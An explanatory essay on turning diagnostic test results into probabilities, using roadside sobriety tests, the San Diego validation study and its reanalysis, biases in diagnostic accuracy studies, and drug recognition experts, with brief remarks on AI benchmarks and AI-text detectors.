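# Reading Test and Benchmark Scores as Probabilities of a Hidden Property

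## What does a test score say about something nobody can see directly?

Diagnostic testing means using an observable result to judge whether an unseen condition is present. Most of its vocabulary comes from medicine, but it is used much more widely. A police officer at the roadside counts signs of drunkenness to judge whether a driver is impaired. A clinic adds up the answers to a questionnaire to judge whether a patient has depression. An AI company asks one of its models virology questions to judge whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. In each case, the tester uses a score that is easy to obtain to judge a hidden property that is hard to observe directly, which is the condition the test is meant to reveal.

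People often convert the score into the probability that the property is present, given that result. This is valid under certain conditions, and the arithmetic is no harder than multiplying and dividing. But people still often make mistakes, largely because they use the same few words for several different quantities.

Suppose an officer tests a driver for impairment, and three people describe the result. The first says she showed four of six signs, which is what the officer saw. The second says the test is 91 percent accurate, which describes how it performed on a group of other people whose condition was established by other means. The third says there is a 91 percent chance she is impaired. (This test and its numbers are invented, though people also quote 91 percent for a real roadside test.) Only the third statement is about whether this driver is impaired, and it does not follow from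 the other two.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for AI systems in *Measurement to Meaning*. If a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, its score of 75 percent is a measurement. It is a claim to say that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a person does, and that claim needs much more support than the score provides. They also separate a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, an abstract concept that can only be measured through proxies. A hidden property can be either. An officer can't see a driver's blood alcohol level, but a laboratory can measure it. Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, so it is much harder to find out how often a test for it is right.

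### One table of 1,000 drivers

Suppose researchers give the six-sign test to 1,000 drivers, then use a better method, called the reference standard, to find out which of them were impaired. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available way of establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. For simplicity, the reference standard in this example makes no errors. The researchers set the cut-off, the score at or above which a result counts as positive, at four signs.

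| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (4 to 6 signs) | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| Negative (0 to 3 signs) | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all those tested who have the property, regardless of their results. Here it is 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. Medical writers usually call it prevalence.

Reading down the columns gives two standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that test positive, here 190 of 200, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of cases without the property that test negative, here 720 of 800, or 90 percent. The other 80 sober drivers test positive, so the false positive rate is 10 percent.

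In the top row, 190 of the 270 drivers who tested positive were impaired, or 70 percent. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct in a given group.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 190 drivers, and differ only in the denominator, which is probably why people mix them up so easily. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) explains that sensitivity assesses the test, while predictive value assesses the person. Logicians call swapping one for the other confusion of the inverse. A dog very likely has four legs, but an animal with four legs is very unlikely to be a dog. Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Diagnostic tests 1* that the test result is all anyone has to go on in practice, so the officer at the roadside knows which row the driver is in and wants to know the column.

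The last definition, the likelihood ratio, connects the two directions. It is how many times more probable a result is when the property is present than when it is absent. Impaired drivers test positive 95 percent of the time and sober ones 10 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 95/10 = 9.5. The ratio for a negative result is 5/90, or about 0.06. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) gives a rule of thumb that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are strong evidence in most circumstances. By that rule, a negative result on the invented test is strong evidence of sobriety, and a positive one falls just short of strong evidence of impairment.

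### From the result to a probability

Bayes' rule, the theorem that says how evidence should change a probability, takes its simplest form in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the cases that have the property with the cases that do not. To turn a probability p into odds, divide p by 1 − p; to turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. For a driver from the table who tests positive:

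- odds before = 200/800 = 0.25
- odds after = 0.25 × 9.5 = 2.375
- probability = 2.375/3.375 = 0.70

This matches the 70 percent from the top row. In full, the multiplication is 200/800 × (190/200) ÷ (80/800). The column totals cancel and leave 190/80, the ratio of impaired to sober drivers in the top row. The rule adds no information to the table, but it is useful because the likelihood ratio may also hold for a group for which nobody has a table.

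The conversion to odds is necessary because multiplying the probability itself can give a result above 100 percent. Here, 0.20 × 9.5 gives 1.9, or a 190 percent chance of impairment. Greenhalgh (1997) makes this mistake in *How to read a paper*, a widely read guide for doctors, when an example about anaemia multiplies a starting probability of 5 percent by a likelihood ratio of 41. With odds, the same figures give about 68 percent.

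Now change the base rate and leave everything else alone. Officers set up a checkpoint and test every driver who comes through, and of 1,000 drivers only 40 are impaired. With the same sensitivity, 38 of those 40 test positive. With the same specificity, so do 96 of the 960 sober drivers. There are 134 positive results, of which 38 are correct:

- odds before = 40/960 = 0.042
- odds after = 0.042 × 9.5 = 0.396
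- probability = 0.396/1.396 = 0.28

A positive result now means a 28 percent chance of impairment instead of 70 percent, even though the test is the same and the driver may have done exactly the same things. By the same rule, the claimed 91 percent chance would require about 52 percent of the tested drivers to be impaired.

The same thing happens with software that tries to detect AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a hypothetical detector that catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If the base rate is one AI-written essay in a hundred, a flag is right about 16 percent of the time, but if the base rate is one half, it is right 95 percent of the time. This is why Altman and Bland (1994) caution in *Diagnostic tests 2* that a high likelihood ratio may show that a test is useful but does not necessarily make a positive result a good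 sign that the condition is present.

There is a further complication for the driver with four signs. She did not merely test positive. She scored exactly at the cut-off, and the 70 percent is an average over everybody at or above it. Suppose that the 1,000 drivers in the original table break down like this:

| Signs shown | Impaired (of 200) | Not impaired (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of impairment |
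|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10 | 720 | 0.06 | 1% |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 70 | 16 | 17.5 | 81% |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 60 | 94% |

Exactly four signs appear in 30 percent of impaired drivers and 7.5 percent of sober ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds of being impaired therefore rise from 0.25 to 1, an even chance. At the checkpoint, the same four signs would mean about a one in seven chance of impairment. Deeks and Altman note that likelihood ratios don't require results to be classed as positive or negative, and that classing them this way may discard useful information. Here it would hide the difference between an even chance of impairment and near certainty.

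### Four numbers that people call accuracy

The invented test is 91 percent accurate in one ordinary sense, because it classified 910 of 1,000 drivers correctly (190 impaired and 720 sober). But people also say "accuracy" when they mean sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value, and the four measures can differ widely.

| What "accurate" may mean | 20% of drivers impaired | 4% of drivers impaired |
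|---|---|---|
| Overall share correct | 91% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 28% |

At the checkpoint, someone who takes "90 percent accurate" as the chance that a driver who failed is impaired will overstate that chance by a factor of three. The change in base rate barely affects the overall share of correct results, because nearly all of the correct results there (864 of 902) are for sober drivers who passed. A test that passed every driver would be right about 96 percent of the people at the checkpoint, a higher share than the six-sign test gets right, but it would never find an impaired driver.

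Grunau and Linn (2018) explain in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* that the overall share of correct results is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of people with and without the condition in the study. If 20% of participants have the condition, a test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right for 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 90 = 91% of them. When researchers recruit the two groups separately, they choose those proportions themselves, for reasons such as budget and convenience, so the overall share partly depends on whom they recruited.

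Tests with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. If the cut-off in the invented study moves from four signs to five, the test misses 60 more impaired drivers and clears 60 more sober ones, so it is still 91 percent accurate overall. But its sensitivity drops from 95 to 65 percent, while its positive predictive value rises from 70 to 87 percent. A police force that wanted to catch impaired drivers would probably prefer the four-sign cut-off, while a defence lawyer worried about wrongful arrests would probably prefer five.

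The word "accuracy" can also cause confusion with AI benchmarks, where it usually means the share of questions a model answered correctly. That share is just the score, like four signs out of six. It doesn't measure how often a benchmark correctly sorts dangerous models from harmless ones, which sensitivity and specificity would describe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or wholly on such pass–fail shares. It objects to treating these shares as calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often the thing in question happens.

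### What a probability claim needs

To say "there is a 70 percent chance that she is impaired", someone has to have three things in hand.

Reading a test score as a probability requires, among other things, a likelihood ratio from a sound study. At a minimum, researchers must have compared the test with a reference standard in enough people with the property and enough people without it. Greenhalgh's invented example of a jury shows how much the number of cases matters. The jury tries ten men for murder, three of whom are guilty, and convicts six, two of them rightly. Its sensitivity is two in three and its positive predictive value is one in three. If it had acquitted one more of the murderers, those figures would have been one in three and one in five, so ten cases are too few to give a reliable likelihood ratio.

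The claim also needs a base rate that someone can defend for the case at hand. The proportion in the study is not a safe default, because the researchers may have fixed it. Drivers whom police stop for weaving across the road are a different group from drivers who happen to reach a checkpoint, and a base rate of 20 percent might be fair for one group and absurd for the other. Often nobody knows the right figure. It is still informative to say that a positive result multiplies the odds by 9.5, but the result cannot supply the missing base rate.

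Finally, we need a reason to think that the study applies to this case, which is easy to overlook because the arithmetic can be done without it. The checkpoint calculation kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while the group changed. Greenhalgh wrote in 1997 that the two are "virtually constant" whatever the base rate. In 2015, Bossuyt and colleagues called it well established that they are not fixed properties of a test, and that they vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. The later view seems right, so the 28 percent figure is what we get if only the base rate falls, and at a real checkpoint sensitivity and specificity might change too.

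In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) imagine a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. About 10 percent of these patients have a bacterial infection. The doctor finds two reports on the test. In one, researchers compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. In the other, researchers tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. The likelihood ratios for a positive result are about 32 and 9. At the 10 percent base rate, a positive result therefore means a 78 percent chance of infection using the hospital figures and a 50 percent chance using the population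 figures. The doctor's patients look much more like the general population than like a mixture of clear-cut hospital cases and orthopaedic patients, so he has reason to use the 50 percent figure.

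## Does failing a roadside sobriety test mean a 91 percent chance of being over the limit?

*Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery at BACs Below 0.10* (Stuster and Burns, 1998) reported that San Diego police officers using three roadside tests were right 91 percent of the time about whether a driver was over the legal limit for alcohol. The limit was a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 percent, which means 0.08 grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US government's road safety agency, paid for the study, and police training material still repeated the 91 percent figure in 2013.

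For the drivers in San Diego, "a 91 percent chance of being over the limit" is nearly right, since 90 percent of those the officers judged to be over the limit actually were. But the 90 percent comes from a different calculation than the 91 percent, and the two figures diverge when the group of drivers changes.

### The three tests

In the eye test, or horizontal gaze nystagmus test, the driver follows a small object with her eyes while the officer watches for nystagmus, an involuntary jerking that alcohol makes more pronounced. The officer checks each eye for three clues: it does not follow smoothly, it jerks when it has turned as far as it will go, or it starts to jerk before it has turned 45 degrees. Four clues out of six count as a fail. In the walk and turn, the driver takes nine heel-to-toe steps along a line, turns and comes back the same way. The officer looks for eight clues, such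 as stepping off the line or starting too soon, and two are enough to fail. In the one-leg stand, the driver holds one foot slightly off the ground for 30 seconds. The clues are swaying, hopping, using the arms for balance and putting the foot down, and two are again enough to fail.

The tests came out of laboratory work for the agency. Burns and Moskowitz (1977), in *Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, had ten officers give six tests to 238 people who had drunk either alcohol or a placebo. (DWI is short for driving while impaired.) The officers said whom they would arrest if the limit were 0.10 percent, as it then was. They were right about 76 percent of the participants, but 47 percent of the people they would have arrested were under the limit. Tharp, Burns and Moskowitz (1981), in *Development and Field Test of Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, then tried the best three tests on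 297 laboratory volunteers, and 81 percent of the classifications were correct. (The San Diego study also had 297 drivers, by coincidence.)

Officers did better at the roadside than in a laboratory, which is surprising because a roadside is a worse place to test balance. Training and experience may be part of the reason, but the San Diego drivers were also easier to classify.

### Where the 91 percent comes from

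Seven officers from the police department's alcohol enforcement unit took part during routine patrols. They stopped people whose driving had caught their attention, gave them the three tests and wrote down an estimate of their blood alcohol. As the last step, they measured it with a breath test, which served as the reference standard. Stuster and Burns left out one driver who refused every kind of alcohol test. The other 297 fall into four groups:

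| Officer's estimate | Measured at 0.08% or more | Measured below 0.08% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% or more | 210 | 24 | 234 |
| Below 0.08% | 4 | 59 | 63 |
| Total | 214 | 83 | 297 |

All the usual measures follow from this table:

- overall share correct = (210 + 59)/297 = 91 percent
- sensitivity = 210/214 = 98 percent
- specificity = 59/83 = 71 percent, so the false positive rate is 29 percent
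- likelihood ratio of a positive estimate = 0.981/0.289 = 3.4
- base rate = 214/297 = 72 percent
- positive predictive value = 210/234 = 90 percent

The probability is high largely because of the base rate, since about 72 percent of the 297 drivers were over the limit. A positive estimate raised the probability from 72 to 90 percent, which is useful, but its likelihood ratio of 3.4 is well short of the 10 that Deeks and Altman suggest for strong evidence. The ratio is also imprecise because only 83 drivers were under the limit, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 5. An estimate below the limit was much stronger evidence that a driver was under it, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.03.

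If only 30 percent of the drivers were over the limit, a positive estimate would raise the odds that a driver was over it from 0.43 to 1.45, which is a 59 percent chance. If 10 percent were over the limit, the odds would rise from 0.11 to 0.38, a 27 percent chance.

| Drivers over the limit | Overall share correct | Chance of being over after a positive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (San Diego) | 91% | 90% |
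| 30% | 79% | 59% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% |

The lower two rows assume that the officers' error rates carry over to the new group, but there is evidence that they would not. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, a review from 2026, describes a study by Wells and colleagues in which American police assessed 9,017 drivers at 156 checkpoints, using a brief interview and the sobriety tests. The police failed to detain more than 60 percent of the drivers who were over 0.08 percent, whereas the San Diego officers missed 2 percent. Only a quarter of the drivers they detained on suspicion of drinking were below 0.05 percent. Most people at a checkpoint are presumably sober, so if the police had been as quick to suspect drivers as the San Diego officers were, they would have detained mostly sober people. They seem to have been much slower to suspect anyone, perhaps because most of the drivers they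 assessed had done nothing wrong.

### Very drunk drivers and borderline ones

*Statistical Evaluation of Standardized Field Sobriety Tests* (Hlastala, Polissar and Oberman, 2005) used the raw San Diego data, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, to examine how often the officers were right at different alcohol levels. They were right about every driver above 0.12 percent, and these drivers made up nearly half the sample (133 of 297, by subtraction from the paper's tables).

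Among the 36 drivers with blood alcohol between 0.07 and 0.09 percent, the officers were right about only 72 percent, and specificity fell to 36 percent. They cleared just five of the 14 drivers who were under the limit. With so few drivers, the 36 percent could easily be off by 20 points, but the drop is still large. In this range, a positive estimate multiplied the odds of being over the limit by only about 1.5, raising the chance from 61 to 70 percent.

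An officer cannot use the 72 percent figure instead of the 91, because she does not know whether the driver is borderline. But the reanalysis shows that 91 percent is an average over very different drivers, and that it would have been lower if fewer of them had been very drunk.

Police patrols tend to produce samples with many very drunk drivers. Burns and Moskowitz pointed this out in 1977, using older data. In roadside surveys, drivers were almost three times as likely to have blood alcohol levels between 0.10 and 0.14 percent as between 0.15 and 0.19 percent. Among arrested drivers, however, 43 percent were in the higher range and 26 percent in the lower one, because police could more easily spot the drunker drivers and be sure about them.

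Hlastala and colleagues also recalculated the overall share of correct classifications for other legal limits, using the same drivers and estimates. The last column below adds the share that someone would get right by saying every driver was over the limit.

| Imaginary legal limit | Drivers at or over it | Officers' share correct | Share correct if everyone is "over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 190 | 90.6% | 64.0% |
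| 0.08% | 214 | 90.6% | 72.1% |
| 0.04% | 268 | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| 0.02% | 288 | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.01% | 293 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

With the limit set at 0.01 percent, the officers were almost always right when they judged a driver to be over it, even though they were no better at detecting alcohol, because only four of the 297 drivers had less alcohol than that.

The share of arrests that are correct, which the literature on these tests calls "arrest accuracy", varies even more strangely with the legal limit. In a commonly cited validation study, it is 1 percent for a limit of 0.30 percent, 34 percent for a limit of 0.15 and 100 percent for a limit of 0.00, which no driver can be under. If this share measured how well the test works, the test would be worst at detecting extreme drunkenness and perfect at detecting a blood alcohol level of zero or more.

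Stuster and Burns got a much lower figure than 93.9 percent when they examined the 0.04 limit themselves. They counted only the 83 drivers below 0.08 percent, which left out the easy cases, and the officers were right about 80 percent of them. They also reported that 94 percent of the decisions to arrest at this limit were correct, but this appears to be a sensitivity reported as a positive predictive value, an error called the confusion of the inverse. In NHTSA's summary of the study, the 94 percent is 51 out of 54. By Hlastala and colleagues' count of the raw data, 54 is the number of drivers who really had between 0.04 and 0.08 percent. If so, 51 out of 54 is the sensitivity. The officers put 65 of the 83 drivers at 0.04 or above and were right about 51, so 78 percent of the decisions to arrest were correct.

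### The officers' judgement and the test scores

The table of 297 drivers compares breath tests with officers' estimates, not with test scores. The officers were supposed to base their estimates on the three tests alone, but the report contained no formula for converting scores into estimates, and each officer used his own judgement.

Hlastala and colleagues found signs that the officers based their alcohol estimates on more than the test scores. They built a model to predict each driver's measured alcohol from the three scores, and deliberately designed it to favor the tests. It explained 56 percent of the variation between drivers, and 76 percent once they added the officer's estimate. If the estimates had come only from the scores, adding them should have made little difference.

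The extra information could have come from the smell of alcohol, slurred speech, the driving or a driver's admission that she had been drinking. It could also have come from the portable breath testers that every officer carried. Price and Cole, two critics whom Hlastala and colleagues cite, suggested that officers may have seen a reading before they wrote down their estimates. The published data don't show whether this happened. If it did, the officers based their estimates partly on the reference standard, and their success would be little evidence of how well the tests work.

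Appearance alone probably doesn't explain this. In an experiment by Brick and Carpenter, also described in *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, 42 police officers watched videos of people who had been drinking. Even at blood alcohol levels of 0.15 to 0.16 percent, about twice the legal limit, the officers recognised intoxication in only 56 percent of cases. However, they couldn't smell alcohol or see bad driving in the videos.

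Greg Kane, a former doctor who advises lawyers, used the San Diego data to check how the tests would do if officers simply followed the scoring rules. In the Dallas Criminal Defense Lawyer Blog's interview *Standard Field Sobriety Test Expert*, he reports that 71 percent of the drivers under 0.08 percent failed the tests. (The officers correctly cleared 71 percent of the same drivers, which seems to be a coincidence.) Even if every driver over the limit also failed, the likelihood ratio of a fail would be at most 1/0.71, or 1.4.

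This is why the same study can yield two very different likelihood ratios. The 3.4 is for an experienced officer's estimate, which may reflect more than the test score, while the 1.4 is for failing the test under its scoring rules.

| Drivers over the limit | Chance after an officer's positive estimate (ratio 3.4) | Chance after a fail by the rules (ratio at most 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 90% | 78% |
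| 30% | 59% | 38% |
| 10% | 27% | 14% |

The right-hand column applies when an officer tells a court only that a driver failed the tests. It rests on Kane's count, which deserves an independent check because he works for lawyers and the blog that interviewed him calls the tests a fraud. His complaint that the validation studies never went through peer review is out of date for the San Diego study, which Stuster later published in a scientific journal as *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery at 0.08%*. But his count fits Hlastala and colleagues' finding that the officers' estimates were more accurate than any estimate the scores could produce.

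The total score had a correlation of 0.69 with measured alcohol, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none, so Kane goes too far when he concludes that a failed test carries no implication of impairment. The main problem is the cut-offs. Under the scoring for 0.04 percent, Kane counted 292 fails among 296 drivers, too many for a fail to distinguish between them. Higher scores are stronger evidence, but Hlastala and colleagues calculated that the total would have to exceed about 17 clues, out of a maximum of 18, before anyone could be 95 percent confident that a particular driver was over 0.08 percent. Some officers also departed from the standard scoring by recording more clues than the test allows, in one case 12 out of 4 on the one-leg stand.

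### Enough for an arrest

Stuster and Burns wrote that the 91 percent could be as high as 94 percent "if explanations for some of the false positives are accepted". That would excuse about ten of the 24. The most obvious excuse is that a driver was only just under the limit, where a breath tester's own margin of error could account for the difference. It is possible to work out from Hlastala and colleagues' tables how many of the 24 were close:

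| Measured alcohol | Drivers | Estimated at 0.08% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.08% | 14 | 9 |
| 0.06 to 0.07% | 11 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.06% | 15 | 4 |
| 0.04 to 0.05% | 14 | 2 |
| Below 0.04% | 29 | 4 |

Nine of the false positives were within a hundredth of a percentage point of the limit, so the excuse is fair for them. But ten were below 0.06 percent, including four below half the legal limit. By the same reasoning, a driver measured at 0.081 percent might really have been under the limit, but Stuster and Burns counted such drivers as successes. Even if we leave out ten false positives, the likelihood ratio rises only to about 5. At a base rate of 30 percent, a positive estimate would then mean a 69 percent chance of being over the limit.

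A better defence of the tests is their purpose. The study was meant to help officers decide whom to arrest, and the officers and prosecutors whom Stuster and Burns interviewed found the tests acceptable for establishing probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States, which requires much less than proof. After an arrest, the officer can have the driver take an evidential breath test, which will clear her if she is under the limit. If the officer wrongly lets a drunk driver go, there is no second test, and the driver goes back on the road. It therefore makes sense to accept a fair number of false positives to miss very few drunk drivers, although an arrest is still serious for a sober person.

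The defence depends on the breath test taking place. Hlastala and colleagues note that courts often have no breath result, and that the sobriety tests then frequently serve as evidence of impairment, and sometimes as evidence that the driver was over 0.08 percent. In those cases, no later test will correct a false positive. Stuster and Burns also called the tests "extremely accurate" at telling drivers above 0.08 percent from those below it. A juror who hears that description along with the 91 percent figure could easily treat a failed test as close to proof that the driver was over the limit.

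### Alcohol in the blood and impairment

The San Diego officers measured drivers' alcohol levels, but nobody in the study measured how well they could drive. Stuster and Burns deal with this in a footnote by defining "driving while impaired" as all driving at or above the legal limit. That is reasonable if the charge is driving with too much alcohol in the blood, but people also cite a failed test as evidence that a driver was impaired in the ordinary sense of being unable to drive safely.

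Being impaired by alcohol and being over the legal limit overlap but are not the same. One limit has to apply to everyone, but Burns and Moskowitz wrote that impairment at a given level of alcohol varies with a person's drinking history, age, physical condition, illness and fatigue. They called the 0.10 percent limit of their day arbitrary and suggested 0.08 percent, because substantial impairment typically set in below 0.10.

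According to Stuster and Burns, experienced drinkers can often do physical and mental tests acceptably with more than 0.10 percent alcohol in their blood, but most of them cannot hide the jerking that the eye test looks for, because it is involuntary. This helps to explain why the eye test was the best single predictor of blood alcohol in San Diego, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the one-leg stand. But the eye test also involves the least skill. If someone's eyes jerk while she walks and balances perfectly well, she is probably over the limit, but the result doesn't show how badly she drives.

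Sober people can also fail. Hlastala and colleagues describe an experiment by Cole and Nowaczyk in which trained officers watched videos of 21 people who had drunk nothing doing the tests. In 46 percent of their decisions, the officers said that the person had had too much to drink. If the hidden property is a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, all of those decisions were wrong. If it is impairment, someone can always defend the decision by saying that the person may have been tired, ill or on medication. Kane says that lawyers often call him about cases in which a driver failed the tests, had no alcohol in her blood and now faces a charge because of an ordinary dose of a prescribed medicine. As he describes it, the prosecution reasons that she must have been impaired because she failed. Without a separate measure of how well she could drive, no evidence could show that a fail was wrong,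 and no one could work out a false positive rate. The San Diego study used a breath test to check the officers' estimates of alcohol, but it had no separate measure of impairment.

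## What must a validation study show before a result can be turned into a probability?

A likelihood ratio comes from a validation study, which compares test results with a reference standard in a defined group. If a flaw in the study distorts the ratio, every probability calculated from it will be wrong too.

Medical researchers have two well-known checklists for such studies. STARD covers reporting, and QUADAS, first published in 2003, helps reviewers judge study quality. The same concerns apply to police tests, and the research on police drug recognition experts shows what happens when studies meet only some of the requirements.

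### Seven requirements and the errors they prevent

The reference standard must be independent of the test. If researchers counted a driver as impaired whenever she failed a roadside test or had a high blood alcohol level, every fail would be correct by definition. Medical writers call this incorporation bias. The reference result can also influence the test result, as may have happened in San Diego, where the officers were carrying breath testers when they wrote down their estimates.

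The people in the study must resemble those who will take the test later. The hospital study of the test for bacterial infection broke this rule by comparing clear-cut cases with orthopaedic patients. Tests make the fewest errors on clear cases, so this selection bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

Everyone in the study must get the reference standard, whatever their test result. Otherwise the study will suffer from verification bias, which is easiest to see with numbers. In the invented study of 1,000 drivers, 270 tested positive (190 impaired and 80 sober) and 730 tested negative (10 impaired and 720 sober). Suppose the researchers had checked all the positives but only one in ten of the negatives, and had found one impaired driver and 72 sober ones among them:

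- sensitivity = 190/191 = 99 percent, when it is really 95
- specificity = 72/152 = 47 percent, when it is really 90
- likelihood ratio of a positive result = 1.9, when it is really 9.5

If the researchers had checked none of the negative results, sensitivity would have come out at 100 percent and specificity at zero, however good or bad the test was. The positive predictive value would not change, since 190 of the 270 positive results would still be correct, but without a likelihood ratio nobody could work out its value at another base rate.

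The assessors must be blinded, meaning that those who score the test and those who apply the reference standard do not know each other's results. A doctor looking at an ambiguous scan is more likely to see a tumour if she knows that the blood test was positive.

The researchers must fix the cut-off before they see the results. If they try every possible cut-off and keep the one that separates the groups best, part of its success will be luck, which will not carry over to a new sample.

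The study needs enough cases without the property, because only they determine the false positive rate. Suppose 30 sober drivers take a test and all pass. The observed false positive rate is zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite. But a test that fails almost one sober driver in ten would still pass all 30 about 5 percent of the time, so the study cannot rule out a likelihood ratio as low as 10. To support a ratio of about 100, it would need about 300 sober drivers, all passing.

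Finally, other researchers must get similar results elsewhere, with different assessors and different participants, because one police force may have unusually skilled officers or unusually easy cases.

### How much the flaws inflate accuracy

Two groups of researchers have measured the effects of these flaws in practice using the diagnostic odds ratio. This sums up a test in one number, the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative one. For the invented six-sign test, it is (190 × 720)/(80 × 10) = 171.

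*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared evaluations of medical tests that had a given flaw with evaluations that did not, using 218 evaluations in all. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did the same with 487 studies from a separate set of reviews. The table shows how many times higher the diagnostic odds ratio was in studies with each flaw than in studies without it, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

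| Flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people compared with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3), for severe cases and healthy controls |
| Different reference standards for different people | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |
| Assessors not fully blinded | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| Some people never checked | no consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |
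| Cut-off chosen afterwards | no figure | 1.3 (0.8 to 1.9) |
| Data collected retrospectively | no figure | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) |

The first row matters most for the choice of participants, although the 4.9 comes from only five studies of two tests. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, so a flawed study can't be corrected by dividing its result by a fixed number such as three. The systematic review *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004) found no good evidence about the effect of choosing cut-offs arbitrarily.

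The small figure for people who were never checked is misleading. Rutjes and colleagues point out that leaving some negative results unchecked tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, which may leave the odds ratio unchanged. In the invented example, with only a tenth of the negatives checked, the diagnostic odds ratio is still (190 × 72)/(80 × 1) = 171, but the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 9.5 to 1.9.

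When a study reports an odds ratio three times too high, the effect on the final probability depends on whether the error is in sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the six-sign test's true odds ratio is 57 instead of 171. If the study overstated only specificity, the true specificity is 75 percent, and a positive result at a base rate of 20 percent means a 49 percent chance of impairment instead of 70 percent. If it overstated only sensitivity, the chance is still 68 percent. After a positive result, errors in specificity usually change the probability most.

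Few studies avoid all of these problems. Fifteen of the 218 evaluations that Lijmer and colleagues examined met all eight of their criteria, and one of the 487 in the later analysis had no design deficiencies.

### Drug recognition experts

A drug recognition expert is a police officer trained to judge whether a driver is under the influence of drugs. Police in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1970s, and forces in all fifty American states and in Canada now use it. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Report of Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022) describes its twelve steps in detail. The expert gives a breath test for alcohol, interviews the arresting officer, questions the driver, and checks her pulse, pupils, muscle tone and skin for signs of drug use. The driver also does balance and coordination tests, including the walk and turn and the one-leg stand. At step 11, the expert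 gives an opinion on whether the driver is under the influence and, if so, which of seven categories of drugs is responsible. Step 12 is a laboratory test of the driver's urine or blood.

The method does well on one requirement, which is that the laboratory results must not influence the expert's opinion. In New Jersey, those results arrive weeks after the expert has filed a report. But the laboratory test shows only that a drug was in the driver's body, not that the driver was impaired.

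Two studies from the 1980s did much to establish the method. NHTSA's *Identifying Types of Drug Intoxication* (1985) describes a laboratory study at Johns Hopkins University in which volunteers took known drugs. When raters judged a volunteer intoxicated, the volunteer had received an active drug 98.7 percent of the time. In *Driving Under the Influence*, an excerpt from his book *Probably Overthinking It*, Downey objects to the choice of volunteers. All were healthy men between 18 and 35, and the researchers screened them and trained them on the tasks. This excluded people with shaky hands or poor balance, who are the most likely to fail while sober.

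The 98.7 percent is also a positive predictive value, so it depends on the share of volunteers who received a drug, which the researchers chose. The study had eight conditions, seven of which were doses of amphetamine, diazepam, secobarbital or marijuana. If the eighth was a placebo and the groups were equal, a rater who called every volunteer intoxicated would have been right 87.5 percent of the time. The figure of 98.7 percent also leaves out volunteers who had taken a drug but whom the raters judged sober.

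### The 18 people whom nobody tested

The second study, *Field Evaluation of the Los Angeles Police Department Drug Detection Procedure* (Compton, 1986), used real police cases. Over three months, 25 experts evaluated 219 people whom other officers had arrested on suspicion of impaired driving. They released 18 after a brief examination because they saw no sign of drugs, and asked the other 201 for blood. Of these, 22 refused and 6 gave only urine, which left 173 blood samples. The laboratory found a drug other than alcohol in 162 of the samples, or 94 percent.

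This is again a positive predictive value, in a group that two officers had already picked out. Nobody tested the 18 people who were released, so the study has no confirmed negative results and cannot give a sensitivity, a specificity or a likelihood ratio without further assumptions.

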